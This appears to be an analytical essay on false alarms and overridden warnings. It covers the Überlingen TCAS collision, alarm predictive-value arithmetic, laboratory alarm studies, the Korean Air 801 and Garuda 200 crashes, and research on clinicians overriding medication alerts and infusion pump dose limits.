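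Johnson's *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004), an independent review for the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, argued that the investigators had offered few insights into how Skyguide should have assessed the risks of the technical work beforehand. It also said the Swiss organisations had missed chances to learn from two earlier near misses with similarities to Überlingen. The BFU described an incident in May 2001 in which the same controller, also working alone, had let two aircraft get too close.

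### Whether TCAS was correct

Eurocontrol specialists simulated the encounter using three sources of data and found that both TCAS units had issued their advisories as designed. The first pair of advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately, so TCAS was correct in the sense used here. The Boeing crew followed its advisory, but the Tupolev crew overrode its own, which led to the collision.

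The BFU found that the controller's order, though late, would also have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted, because the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet while the Tupolev descended. The danger arose because one crew followed the controller while the other followed TCAS.

TCAS told the Boeing crew to descend, which was right only if the Tupolev climbed. The Tupolev was also descending, so the Boeing crew followed it down by obeying. Both aircraft had lost about 1,100 feet when they collided, so the Boeing would have passed well above the Tupolev if its crew had ignored the alarm and stayed level. The order to increase the descent also reduced the gap between them. The BFU could not establish whether the Boeing's pilots had noticed that the other aircraft was descending too, and it concluded that they had reacted correctly.

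Both aircraft had version 7 of TCAS, which could reverse an order if a crew did the opposite of what it was told. Four conditions had to hold:

- At least nine seconds had passed since the first resolution advisory.
- At least four seconds remained before the calculated collision.
- The new direction would give a larger predicted gap than the old one, and more than 100 feet.
- The aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction.

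The last condition was hard to meet when both aircraft were descending together. At 21:35:24 they were descending at almost the same rate and were less than 100 feet apart in height. The conditions for a reversal were never met, so the Boeing's unit kept issuing advisories to descend and the Tupolev's kept issuing advisories to climb. The designers had made the conditions this strict because frequent reversals would have made pilots trust the advisories less.

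Engineers had developed a TCAS modification, CP 112, before the accident. When Eurocontrol simulated the encounter with it, TCAS reversed its first orders. The aircraft would have passed safely if the Boeing's crew had followed the new order to climb while the Tupolev continued down. The version installed that night therefore gave good advice at the start but worked poorly once one crew rejected it.

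### The near-collision in Japan

Seventeen months earlier, two Japan Air Lines aircraft had come very close to colliding in much the same way. On 31 January 2001, a conflict alert warned controllers in Tokyo that a climbing Boeing 747 was approaching a DC-10 in level flight. According to the FAA, the controller mixed up the flight numbers and told the 747 to descend. The 747's crew had just started down when their TCAS ordered a climb. They kept descending while the DC-10's crew also descended, as its own TCAS had ordered.

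This time the pilots could see each other well enough to avoid a collision. The 747's crew dived abruptly to pass under the DC-10, and the manoeuvre seriously injured seven passengers and two cabin attendants.

The Japanese investigators had been preparing recommendations for several months, including that ICAO stress the need to follow resolution advisories, but did not release them until a few weeks after Überlingen. As with the Davis-Besse warnings before Three Mile Island, people had identified the mistake before it killed anyone, but the lesson had not reached the crews who needed it.

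### A rule that the advisory comes first

On 1 October 2002, well before finishing its report, the BFU recommended that ICAO give resolution advisories priority over controllers' instructions. In March 2003, the ICAO Council adopted changes, effective 27 November that year, that strengthened the procedures on following an advisory and never manoeuvring against one. A new standard also required airlines to cover collision avoidance and the use of TCAS in their operations manuals, including the training crews would need.

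A rule that always put the controller first would also have prevented the collision at Überlingen, if both crews had followed it. The argument for putting TCAS first is that it issues a resolution advisory only once ordinary separation has failed, often because a controller has made a mistake, as in Tokyo. The crew then has about half a minute, which is too little time to discuss the conflict with the controller. The controller may also be working from older information. The Zurich radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, so the controller there still believed the Boeing was at 36,000 feet, while TCAS recalculated every second.

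The main objection to requiring pilots to follow TCAS is that it takes away the captain's judgement. The BFU accepted that the pilot should in principle have the final decision, but argued that he "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". According to FlightGlobal, Eurocontrol's position was that a TCAS advisory overrides everything except fundamental dangers such as hitting the ground. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

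Controllers already had a rule against changing an aircraft's path during a resolution advisory, but it applied only after the pilot had reported the manoeuvre. The Tupolev crew never reported its advisory, and the controller missed the Boeing's report, so he could not know that his second order contradicted TCAS. The BFU recommended that aircraft send their advisories to controllers automatically.

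### Version 7.1

Giving the advisory priority still left the system dependent on pilots, who do not always comply, although some later autopilots can fly the manoeuvre themselves. Version 7.1 of TCAS, published in June 2008, partly addressed this problem. According to the FAA, it allowed more reversals of advisories in a vertical chase, where both aircraft climb or descend together. Überlingen and the Japanese near-collision both prompted the change.

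Eurocontrol's simulation is the best evidence of what such a change could have done at Überlingen, but it tested CP 112, not the finished version 7.1. It also assumed that the Boeing's crew would promptly follow a second order that reversed the first. More reversals can therefore protect people from one crew's override if the other crew obeys.

Version 7.1 also replaced a confusing instruction. In some encounters, TCAS had announced "adjust vertical speed, adjust", which meant that the crew should climb or descend more slowly. Pilots occasionally climbed or descended faster instead. The new instruction was "level off, level off".

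## How false alarms teach people to ignore true ones

Unlike the Tupolev's pilots, who had hardly any experience of collision alarms, many operators hear an alarm every day. It is nearly always false, so they learn to carry on working. When the danger is real, they carry on as usual, or the alarm doesn't sound because someone switched it off long ago.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called the neglect of automation *disuse*. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a dissertation on how people work with unreliable alarms, contrasts disuse with *misuse*, which means relying on automation too much. Both terms imply a mistake, but whether an operator is wrong to ignore a particular alarm depends on how often that alarm is right and what is at stake.

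### Why a good detector can give mostly false alarms

The *predictive value* of an alarm is the share of alarms that signal a real hazard. It depends on three quantities:

- the sensitivity *s*, the share of real hazards that set off the alarm
- the false alarm rate *f*, the share of hazard-free checks that set it off anyway
- the hazard frequency *h*, the share of all checks in which a hazard is present

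A share *s* × *h* of all checks produces a true alarm, and a share *f* × (1 − *h*) produces a false one. Therefore:

predictive value = *s* × *h* / (*s* × *h* + *f* × (1 − *h*))

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 99 percent and a false alarm rate of 1 percent, and a hazard is present in 1 of 10,000 checks. In 10,000 checks, it will give an average of 0.99 true alarms and about 100 false ones. Its predictive value, the share of alarms that are true, is 0.99 / 100.98, or just under 1 percent, so about 99 percent of its alarms are false. The 1 percent false alarm rate is the share of hazard-free checks that set off an alarm, but people can easily mistake it for the share of alarms that are false.

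Raising the detector's sensitivity to 100 percent would still leave the predictive value at about 1 percent. The designer would have to cut the false alarm rate to 1 in 10,000 to make half the alarms true. Requiring two of the original detectors to agree would also achieve this if their errors were independent, but the pair would miss about 2 percent of hazards instead of 1 percent. Errors often aren't independent, because the steam that sets off one smoke alarm may well set off the one next to it.

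Getty, Swets and colleagues noted in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995) that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have a low predictive value, meaning that only a small share of their alarms are true. According to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 air traffic control conflict alerts from 11 months of traffic in West Africa's upper airspace and judged 313 of them false, a predictive value of about 0.6 percent.

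A detector that checks often can produce many false alarms in a short time. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) describes a system that uses sound to warn drivers of hidden hazards. Its designers allowed false alarms in 1 percent of the short stretches of sound it analysed, and measured 58 false alarms per hour of hazard-free driving. They tested it on only about six minutes of such driving, so the figure is based on about six alarms.

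*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measures the trade-off between false alarms and misses for AI systems that check work for errors. When the researchers gave the checkers a detailed record of how the work was done, the miss rate fell from 1.4 percent to zero, but the false alarm rate rose from 39 to 60 percent. Over 1,000 items, half of them flawed, that means 7 fewer misses and 105 more false alarms, so the change is worthwhile only if a miss does at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. If just 1 percent of the items were flawed and the error rates stayed the same, a miss would have to do nearly 1,500 times as much harm.

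### When ignoring an alarm makes sense

Suppose complying with an alarm causes a loss *C*, whether or not the alarm is true, and ignoring a true alarm causes a loss *L* that complying would have prevented. If the alarm's predictive value, the fraction of alarms that are true, is *p*, then ignoring an alarm causes an average loss of *p* × *L*. An operator who wants to minimize the average loss should therefore comply when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, which means *L* is more than 1/*p* times *C*.

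For the detector above, the loss must be more than about 102 times the cost. The table shows how this ratio changes with the frequency of the hazard when the sensitivity and false alarm rate stay the same.

| Hazard present in | True alarms per 10,000 checks | False alarms per 10,000 checks | Predictive value | Comply if the loss exceeds the cost by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 checks | 990 | 90 | 92% | 1.1 |
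| 1 of 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% | 2 |
| 1 of 1,000 | 9.9 | 99.9 | 9% | 11 |
| 1 of 10,000 | 0.99 | 99.99 | 1% | 102 |

A plant that becomes safer in other ways thus makes its own alarms less believable.

Suppose stopping a production line costs $1,000, a real fault would do $50,000 of damage, and just under 1 percent of alarms are true. Ignoring an alarm then costs about $490 on average, so the operator is right to let the line run. But an operator who keeps ignoring alarms will eventually ignore a true one, and the damage will happen. Over 100 ignored alarms, the chance that at least one was true is about 63 percent. An investigator will then find that the operator ignored a correct alarm, even though ignoring alarms was the cheaper policy.

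Now suppose the fault would do $1 million of damage. Ignoring an alarm then costs about $9,800 on average, nearly ten times as much as stopping the line, so the operator should stop every time. But an operator who ignores 50 alarms in a row still has a 61 percent chance of seeing no harm. He learns from experience how often the alarm is wrong, but he learns nothing about the size of the loss until an accident happens.

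Operators can often check an alarm before deciding whether to obey or ignore it. In the $50,000 case, stopping the line isn't worthwhile, but inspecting the machine is if it costs less than about $480. Schuler gives a general version of this rule, which he credits to Yang. If every right decision earns the same amount that every wrong one loses, and a check loses half that amount, a person should ignore alarms with a predictive value below 25 percent, comply above 75 percent, and check in between.

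People who know their surroundings can also sort alarms by kind. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites figures from the company Vectra AI showing that security teams receive 4,484 alerts a day on average, cannot deal with 67 percent of them, and report that 83 percent are false. The paper describes analysts as rationally learning to ignore the kinds of alert that harmless local activity explains. This is better than ignoring alerts at random, but an attack that resembles the harmless activity will get through. The paper puts the share of invalid alarms in hospitals at 85 to 99.4 percent, and clinicians there also routinely dismiss medication alerts.

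### What people do in the laboratory

Under the rule above, an operator who can't tell true alarms from false ones should comply with every alarm of a given kind or with none. But most people don't respond this way. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding coordination task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. About 90 percent of the students matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, answering roughly half the alarms when half were true. About 10 percent answered all or none.

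If missing a true alarm and answering a false one are equally bad, matching is a poor compromise. When 75 percent of alarms are true, someone who answers all of them makes the right choice 75 percent of the time. Someone who matches, answering a random 75 percent of them, is right only 62.5 percent of the time. If people also matched when only 1 percent of alarms were true, a rate far below any the students experienced, they would answer one alarm in 100 and almost certainly miss the true one.

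The students also saw and heard alarms of different urgency, from green to red. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, his dissertation on the same experiment, Bliss (1993) reported that response rates varied only modestly with how critical the alarm was and how hard the main task was.

Later experiments support the general pattern. Schuler combined data from 22 studies in which people did another task while an imperfect system advised them. When an alarm's predictive value (the share of its alarms that are true) was 10 points higher, the share of alarms that people obeyed without checking was about 7 points higher. People checked less often as alarms became more reliable, though only three of the studies measured checking. They moved from mostly checking alarms to mostly obeying them at a predictive value of around 70 percent.

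False alarms and misses affect people differently. Researchers distinguish *compliance*, acting when the alarm sounds, from *reliance*, trusting that all is well when it is silent. One would expect false alarms to reduce compliance and misses to reduce reliance. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether the two effects were separate.

They had 32 students keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching for faults on a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. A fault occurred in half of the 80 test trials. The students worked in four groups:

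- one had no alarm
- one had a perfect alarm
- one had an alarm that caught all 40 faults but also gave 32 false alarms
- one had an alarm that never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 faults

The last two alarms were both right in 60 percent of trials, and the students knew which kind of error to expect.

Students responded to a fault in 0.41 seconds on average with the perfect alarm and 0.91 seconds with no alarm. With the alarm that often sounded falsely, they took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm. They still accepted 93 percent of the true alarms and only 35 percent of the false ones, so they were evidently checking the gauge before responding. In this experiment, false alarms slowed people's responses but rarely made them ignore a real fault.

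Students whose alarm missed faults responded as quickly as the perfect-alarm group when the alarm did sound, but they had to keep watching the gauge, and their tracking suffered. Students who had many false alarms responded more slowly than the perfect-alarm group and also tracked worse, even while the alarm was silent and they had no need to look at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggested that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people stop trusting the whole system. However, their groups had only eight students each, and faults were far more common than most real hazards.

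*Dual-Task Performance Consequences* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reported a partly different result. Student pilots did a tracking task similar to flying while monitoring a display that alerted them to conflicting traffic. As false alerts increased, the pilots complied less, as expected, but their tracking improved. Perhaps these pilots simply disregarded more alerts and so had more attention left for tracking, while Dixon's students used theirs for double-checking.

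### Air traffic controllers who did not stop listening

The best test outside the laboratory found no such loss of response to true alerts. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined aircraft tracks around 495 real-world conflict alerts to see whether controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored true ones or reacted to them later. Of these alerts, 45 percent were false, ranging from 28 to 58 percent across centres.

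In one study, air traffic controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. But the researchers found no evidence that these controllers left true alerts unanswered or responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded. The researchers concluded that the false alert rate did not appear to cause "cry wolf" behaviour and that the alerting software needed no substantial change.

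This is strong evidence that false alarms don't always make professionals careless. Controllers watch the traffic constantly, so they have often seen a conflict before the system alerts them to it. They can use their own judgement to dismiss a false alert. When a conflict was hard to visualise, they depended more on the system for warnings but complied with them less.

The finding may not extend to alarms that are false much more often. More than half of the alerts in the study were true, so they were closer in reliability to the best alarms in the Bliss experiment than to the West African ones. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that nuisance alerts were more common at American centres that control traffic between airports, making up 62 percent of conflict alerts and 91 percent of low-altitude warnings. They based the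 estimates partly on whether and when controllers responded, so they could have counted a true alert as a nuisance because a controller wrongly ignored it. Their figures are therefore a poor guide to whether controllers were ignoring the right alerts.

The low-altitude warnings were the less believable of the two, and one of these had already played a part in a disaster.

### Korean Air 801

At about 1:42 a.m. on 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 from Seoul flew into Nimitz Hill on Guam, about three miles from the runway. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board.

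The *glideslope*, a radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway at the right angle, was out of service, so the crew had to descend in steps. They had to stay above 2,000 feet until one marker and above 1,440 feet until they passed a radio beacon. According to the FAA's *Boeing 747-300*, a case study based on the investigators' findings, the captain twice had the next lower altitude set too early. The aircraft kept descending on autopilot and went below 1,440 feet about two nautical miles before the beacon.

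Guam's radar had a minimum safe altitude warning system, which alerted controllers when an aircraft flew too low. It originally covered everything within 54 nautical miles of the radar, but it produced so many nuisance alerts that the FAA turned it off in that area. On the night of the crash, it could give a warning only for aircraft between 54 and 55 nautical miles out. The investigators concluded that the full system would have given the controller 64 seconds' warning, enough time to alert the crew.

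Whether this would have saved the aircraft is less certain. The approach controller had stopped monitoring the flight after passing it to the tower, so someone would have had to notice the alert, and the crew would then have had to act on the controller's message. They had already failed to react to alerts from the aircraft's ground proximity warning system. When it warned of a high sink rate, the first officer said the rate was "ok". A controller's direct warning might have been harder to dismiss, but the FAA says only that it would "perhaps avert the accident". The case that the system was correct is therefore weaker than the case for emergency cooling at Three Mile Island.

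The official American accident report, the NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), named two probable causes: the captain's poor briefing and execution of the approach, and his colleagues' failure to monitor him. The contributing factors were the captain's fatigue, the airline's training, and the FAA's "intentional inhibition" of the warning system and inadequate management of it.

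On Guam, the FAA responded to nuisance alerts by reducing the warning system's sensitivity to almost zero near the airport, where aircraft fly lowest. The controllers therefore heard no warning that night. This fits the false-alarm account, although the warning was lost through an organisation's decision rather than through controllers gradually learning to ignore it. Uber made a similar trade-off two decades later when it suppressed braking in its test cars to keep them from reacting to false alarms.

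The investigators attributed the crew's failure to react to confusion, a poor briefing and preoccupation with the glideslope, which the captain at one point believed was working. They did not attribute it to earlier false alarms.

### Garuda 200

On 7 March 2007 a Garuda Indonesia Boeing 737 approached Yogyakarta much too fast and too steeply, and ran off the end of the runway. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives records that 21 people died and 119 survived. According to AeroSafety World (2008), which summarised the Indonesian investigators' final report, the captain landed despite 15 alerts and warnings from the ground proximity warning system during the approach and two calls from the copilot to abandon the landing.

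The warnings were correct in the sense used here. If the captain had climbed away at any of the earlier ones, the aircraft would not have reached the runway at that speed. The investigators' explanation did not involve false alarms, although this looks like an extreme case of a person who no longer listens to an alarm. The passage quoted by Aircrew Buzz (2007), an aviation blog, describes the captain's attention as "fixated or channelized" on landing and says he "either did not hear, or disregarded" the warnings and the copilot's calls.

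The rule for ignoring alarms describes a pilot who hears an alarm but discounts it because he has learned to distrust it. Acute stress can instead narrow a person's attention until he barely takes in an alarm he would otherwise trust, an effect that *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* calls attentional tunnelling. The investigators could not tell which had happened in the cockpit. But the captain also failed to act on two calls from a colleague sitting beside him, which a history of false ground warnings would not explain.

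A more reliable alarm would probably not have helped, since all the evidence that the approach was unsafe was already available. The investigators instead cited training records that showed no simulator practice or checks in responding to ground proximity warnings. They also cited the copilot's failure to take control, which company procedures required once he saw the captain repeatedly ignoring the warnings.

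## Clinicians who override medication alerts and pump dose limits

Doctors override medication alerts so often that researchers can study thousands of overrides at a time. Hospital software logs each alert and the doctor's response, and the patient's chart usually shows what happened next. These records include the far more common overrides that did no harm, which accident inquiries leave out, so researchers can better estimate how often people are right to override.

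### How a drug order sets off an alert

A doctor orders a drug by choosing it on a screen and entering the dose and frequency. Before the order goes through, the software checks it against the patient's record, using a database of rules that hospitals mostly buy from a vendor. An alert window interrupts the order if, for example, the patient has a recorded allergy to the drug, takes a second drug that interacts with it, or has kidneys too weak to clear the usual dose. The doctor can then change or cancel the order. Most medication alerts are soft limits, so the doctor can also override them and continue, sometimes after picking a reason from a list.

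The rules cover much more than exact matches. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, studied allergy alerts at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital. The software there looks for three kinds of match:

- a definite match, where the ordered drug is the one on the patient's allergy list
- a probable match, where the two drugs belong to the same class, such as codeine and morphine
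- a possible match, where they belong to a wider group that might cause similar reactions, such as the diuretic furosemide and the antibiotic Bactrim

Only 9.7 percent of the alerts were definite matches.

### Current override rates

In 2023 prescribers at the Alabama hospital received 101,492 allergy alerts and overrode 98.9 percent of them. In 70 percent of cases the patient had already received the drug. In 52 percent the patient had received it after the allergy was recorded, which suggests that many of these patients could tolerate it. Masud and colleagues think the hospital could perhaps safely suppress between 52 and 70 percent of the alerts. But they inferred tolerance from patients having received the drug, and those patients may have reacted to it.

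False alerts explain much of the overriding, but doctors also seem to have stopped distinguishing false alerts from real ones. If they were picking out the false ones, they should have overridden far more often when the patient had taken the drug before, but the rates were 98.9 percent for these patients and 98.8 percent for the rest. Even when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, prescribers overrode 98.5 percent of alerts. Physicians told the researchers that they often expect a false alert and pick a meaningless reason for overriding it, such as the default. However, the rates could also be nearly equal because many of the remaining alerts were false too, since they concerned only loosely related drugs.

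Clinicians can be much more selective about which alerts they override. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. From 2020 to 2024, clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 such alerts, or 63 percent. They overrode 60 percent when the patient had a previous prescription for this type of painkiller, but only 37 of the other 949, or about 4 percent. Perhaps clinicians accepted these alerts more often than others because the information was new to them. A doctor can ask a patient about past reactions to codeine, but neither of them can detect a gene variant without a test.

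Researchers disagree about whether receiving more alerts makes clinicians more likely to override them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, cites a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than nurses who received fewer than 10. That study relied partly on self-reports. Other researchers found that physicians who saw an average of 1.3 drug interaction alerts a day overrode them at high rates, and that physicians who saw more alerts did not override a larger share. If doctors override alerts mainly because the alerts are irrelevant, showing them fewer won't help unless the remaining ones are more relevant.

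### How reviewers judge an override

An *appropriate override* is one that reviewers judge right for the case, using set criteria. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies of medication alerts. Average override rates ranged from 46.2 to 96.2 percent, and the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4 to 100 percent. Reviewers typically used guidelines and clinical experience to write criteria for each type of alert, then checked the criteria against the patient's chart.

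One of these studies covered six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in 2016 and 2017. Staff there overrode 88.5 percent of 24,231 alerts. The researchers selected 2,448 overrides of clinically important kinds, and two pharmacists independently reviewed each one. The pharmacists considered, for example, whether the patient had already taken the drug without trouble, what allergic reaction the chart described, and whether the patient was dying and receiving the drug only for comfort. They judged 81.6 percent of these overrides appropriate.

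Two other reviewers, who did not know these verdicts, then looked for *adverse drug events*, injuries from the use of a drug. They found 16.5 per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and how ill the patients were, the odds of an adverse event were about six times as high for inappropriate overrides. This supports the criteria used to judge the overrides, but doesn't prove that the overrides caused the harm. Of the 56 events, the reviewers considered only four definite, and many were lengthened QT intervals, a warning sign on a heart tracing, rather than injuries a patient would notice.

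In one far more serious event, a patient arrived with a QT interval that was already too long. Staff overrode an alert and added trazodone, a sedating antidepressant, to a home medicine that interacts with it. The patient was also receiving a third drug, for agitation. The patient's heart stopped, and the patient died a few days later. The reviewers concluded only that the override had possibly contributed.

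Whether reviewers judge an override appropriate can depend heavily on their criteria. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018) also covered six intensive care units, during some of the same months. Its reviewers called an interaction override inappropriate if the drug combination put the patient at risk of the harm the alert warned about, however rare that harm was. They judged none of the 15 interaction overrides appropriate, compared with 82 percent in the Boston study. The samples also differed. The 15 were overrides for which the doctor had chosen the reason "Inaccurate warning", and a warning about a rare but real risk is not inaccurate.

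Reviewers in both studies agreed with each other more than 90 percent of the time, which shows only that they applied their criteria consistently. A team with stricter criteria could agree just as often and reach very different totals.

### Why the figures vary by type of alert

In *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017) studied three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Staff overrode 73.3 percent of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. About 60 percent of overrides were appropriate, but this share varied greatly by alert type. The table compares their results with those from the Boston intensive care units, mostly as Poly and colleagues report them.

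| Alert about | Override rate, Boston | Appropriate overrides, Boston | Appropriate overrides, Nanji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded allergy | 83.6% | 83.4% | 96.5% |
| Drug interaction | 91.9% | 82.0% | 62.0% |
| Dose | 96.8% | 43.9% | – |
| Patient's age | 2.3% | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| Kidney function | 97.1% | 87.5% | 2.2% |
| Duplicate drug | – | – | 98% |

The two figures for kidney alerts come from different kinds of alert. About half of the kidney alerts in the Boston sample concerned electrolytes such as potassium, and the researchers considered these clinically insignificant. The hospital's earlier, home-built system had no electrolyte alerts, and staff had tailored its kidney alerts to be as specific as possible. The kidney alerts in Nanji's study suggested a substitute for the drug the doctor had ordered, and the doctors were nearly always wrong to reject them.

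The share of appropriate overrides therefore reflects the alerts as much as the doctors. If doctors override every alert, the share of overrides that are wrong roughly equals the alerts' predictive value, the share that signal a real hazard. If 10 percent of the alerts are right, about 90 percent of those overrides will be appropriate, even if nobody read the alerts.

*Renal medication-related clinical decision support (CDS) alerts and overrides* (Shah, Amato and colleagues, 2021) examined alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital, 37,100 to change a dose because of poor kidney function and 5,095 to avoid a drug altogether. Staff overrode all of them. According to EHRIntelligence's *Users Override Clinical Decision Support Alerts at High Rates*, the researchers judged 12.5 percent of the dose alerts and 90.5 percent of their overrides appropriate. For the alerts to avoid a drug, they judged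 29.6 percent of the alerts and 76.5 percent of the overrides appropriate. Because doctors overrode every alert, the high rate of appropriate overrides for dose alerts isn't evidence of good judgement. The researchers also found five adverse events, four of which followed inappropriate overrides.

By contrast, staff in the Boston units obeyed nearly all of the age alerts, and most of their few overrides were wrong. A low share of appropriate overrides can therefore be a sign of a good alert.

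### The most dangerous drug combinations

Doctors also override alerts about drug combinations that they should almost never prescribe. In *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, Edrees, Amato and colleagues (2020) examined a year of alerts in a newly installed commercial system. The most severe alerts were for combinations that had previously counted as "hard stops", which block an order outright. Doctors could now override these alerts, and did so 87.3 percent of the time. Reviewers judged only one of these 193 overrides (0.5 percent) appropriate.

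The study's often-quoted overall figure, 45.4 percent appropriate, understates the share of overrides that were appropriate, because the reviewers examined all 193 of the most severe overrides but only 371 of the 15,125 others. They judged 68.7 percent of those 371 appropriate and nearly all of the 193 inappropriate. Weighting the two groups by their real numbers gives an overall figure of about 68 percent.

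Patients received the drug after three-quarters of the overrides that the reviewers examined. An adverse event followed in 9.4 percent of cases where the override was inappropriate and 4.3 percent of cases where it was appropriate, so even a doctor who wrongly overrides an alert will usually see no harm. Blocking the most severe combinations again is one remedy, but an alert that doctors could not override caused other harms in a trial.

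In a smaller study, *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017) reported much higher rates of alerts and overrides with a commercial system than with the hospital's earlier in-house one. They reviewed 43 overrides of alerts about drug combinations the system listed as contraindicated and found no adverse events. With so few cases, the true rate of adverse events could still be as high as about 7 percent.

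### Filtering alerts with machine learning

Some hospitals are trying to replace fixed rules with machine learning. The software learns from past records which prescriptions are usual for which patients, and flags unusual ones. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* describes a 2025 test of one such system, MedGuard, which produced alerts for 2.28 percent of 438,596 prescriptions. Doctors accepted 56.55 percent of the alerts, a far higher share than they usually accept from rule-based systems. But some of the accepted alerts led the doctor only to add a missing diagnosis to the record, which may not have made the patient any safer.

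In an earlier test of MedGuard, doctors overrode 38.7 percent of alerts, and reviewers judged only 2.2 percent of those overrides appropriate. As with the age alerts in Boston, doctors had fewer good reasons to override alerts when the alerts were better.

Sheba Medical Center in Israel found that another system, MedAware, gave nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's old one, and that these alerts were five times more clinically relevant, according to *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, a 2026 collection of case studies. If that means the share of relevant alerts was five times as high, the number of relevant alerts fell by about 95 percent. MedAware may therefore miss some real dangers.

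In a study at two Boston medical centres, MedAware gave 10,668 alerts, 68.2 percent of which the existing system would not have given. Reviewers checked a random sample against patients' charts and judged 79.7 percent of the sample clinically valid. The two kinds of system may work best together, with machine learning finding unusual prescriptions and a short list of fixed rules covering the most dangerous ones.

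There is less evidence for filters that hide irrelevant alerts. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, a review from September 2026, describes a prototype, HELIOT, that sorted allergy alerts better than conventional rules, but the tests used synthetic patients. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, also a 2026 review, reports that filters that learn from each prescriber's responses have worked in single-site studies.

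If a filter learns from doctors' responses and treats an override as a sign that the alert was useless, it will hide the alerts that doctors wrongly override. In the study by Edrees and colleagues, these would have included almost all of the most severe combinations. A safer filter would learn from reviewers' judgements or patients' outcomes, but both take much longer to collect.

### Dose limits on infusion pumps

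An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, and a single wrong keystroke can cause a large overdose. APSF (2003), the newsletter of an American foundation for anaesthesia patient safety, describes a pump in a newborn unit that someone set to 304 millilitres an hour instead of 3.4. In another case, the order for a heart drug was in micrograms per minute, but someone programmed the pump in micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the patient received 60 times the intended dose.

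"Smart" pumps guard against such mistakes with a *drug library*, a list of the hospital's dose limits for each drug. The nurse selects the drug and enters the dose, and the pump checks the dose against a soft and a hard limit. If a drug had a soft limit of 10 and a hard limit of 20, for example, a nurse who typed 12 would get a warning and could continue, but one who typed 120 would have to correct the entry. Hospitals can set different limits for different wards, patient groups and body weights, as *Centralized Pump Monitoring System* explains.

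However, a nurse can bypass a pump's hard limit by leaving the drug library and entering a rate in *basic mode*, where the dose limits don't apply.

Rothschild and colleagues (2005), in *A controlled trial of smart infusion pumps to improve medication safety*, tested whether dose limits reduced serious errors among critically ill patients. They used the same pumps throughout but turned off the safety feedback during the first and third eight-week periods, which served as controls. Over 744 admissions they found 219 medication errors, including 25 preventable adverse drug events and 155 potentially harmful errors that nobody caught in time. Turning the feedback on did not reduce the rate of serious errors.

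Nurses often bypassed the library during the trial, and its limits can't prevent errors in infusions programmed without it. The result shows that the pumps did not help as nurses used them, but it does not show how much they would help if nurses always used the library. Even then, the limits would miss some errors. The most common errors included wrong doses of drugs that nurses adjust as the patient's condition changes, and a wrong dose can easily fall within the permitted range. *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology*, a 2026 expert panel report, points out that the pump also depends on the user to attach it to the right patient.

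Nurses now seem to use the drug library much more, but they override most of its warnings. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions, of which nurses ran about 4 percent in basic mode. The pumps gave about one alert for every three infusions that used the library, including warnings about large single changes to the rate of a running infusion. Nurses overrode 92.9 percent of soft limit alerts and 97.8 percent of the rate change warnings.

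The data run from 2014 to 2020, so these figures are less current than their publication date suggests. All the researchers work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps, and the data come from a single type of pump. Use of the library also varied widely, and at the site that used it least, nurses ran more than a quarter of infusions without it.

The researchers counted nearly 426,000 "good catches", alerts that led to reprogramming, or about 3 for every 100 infusions in the library. Hard limits accounted for 68 percent of these, although they produced only a small fraction of the alerts. Nurses changed the settings after fewer than 4 percent of the warnings they could override. This suggests that hard limits lead to most of the useful corrections, but the count exaggerates their success because it includes every hard limit alert, possibly even those after which nurses switched to basic mode.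 The data also could not show whether the original settings would have harmed anyone.

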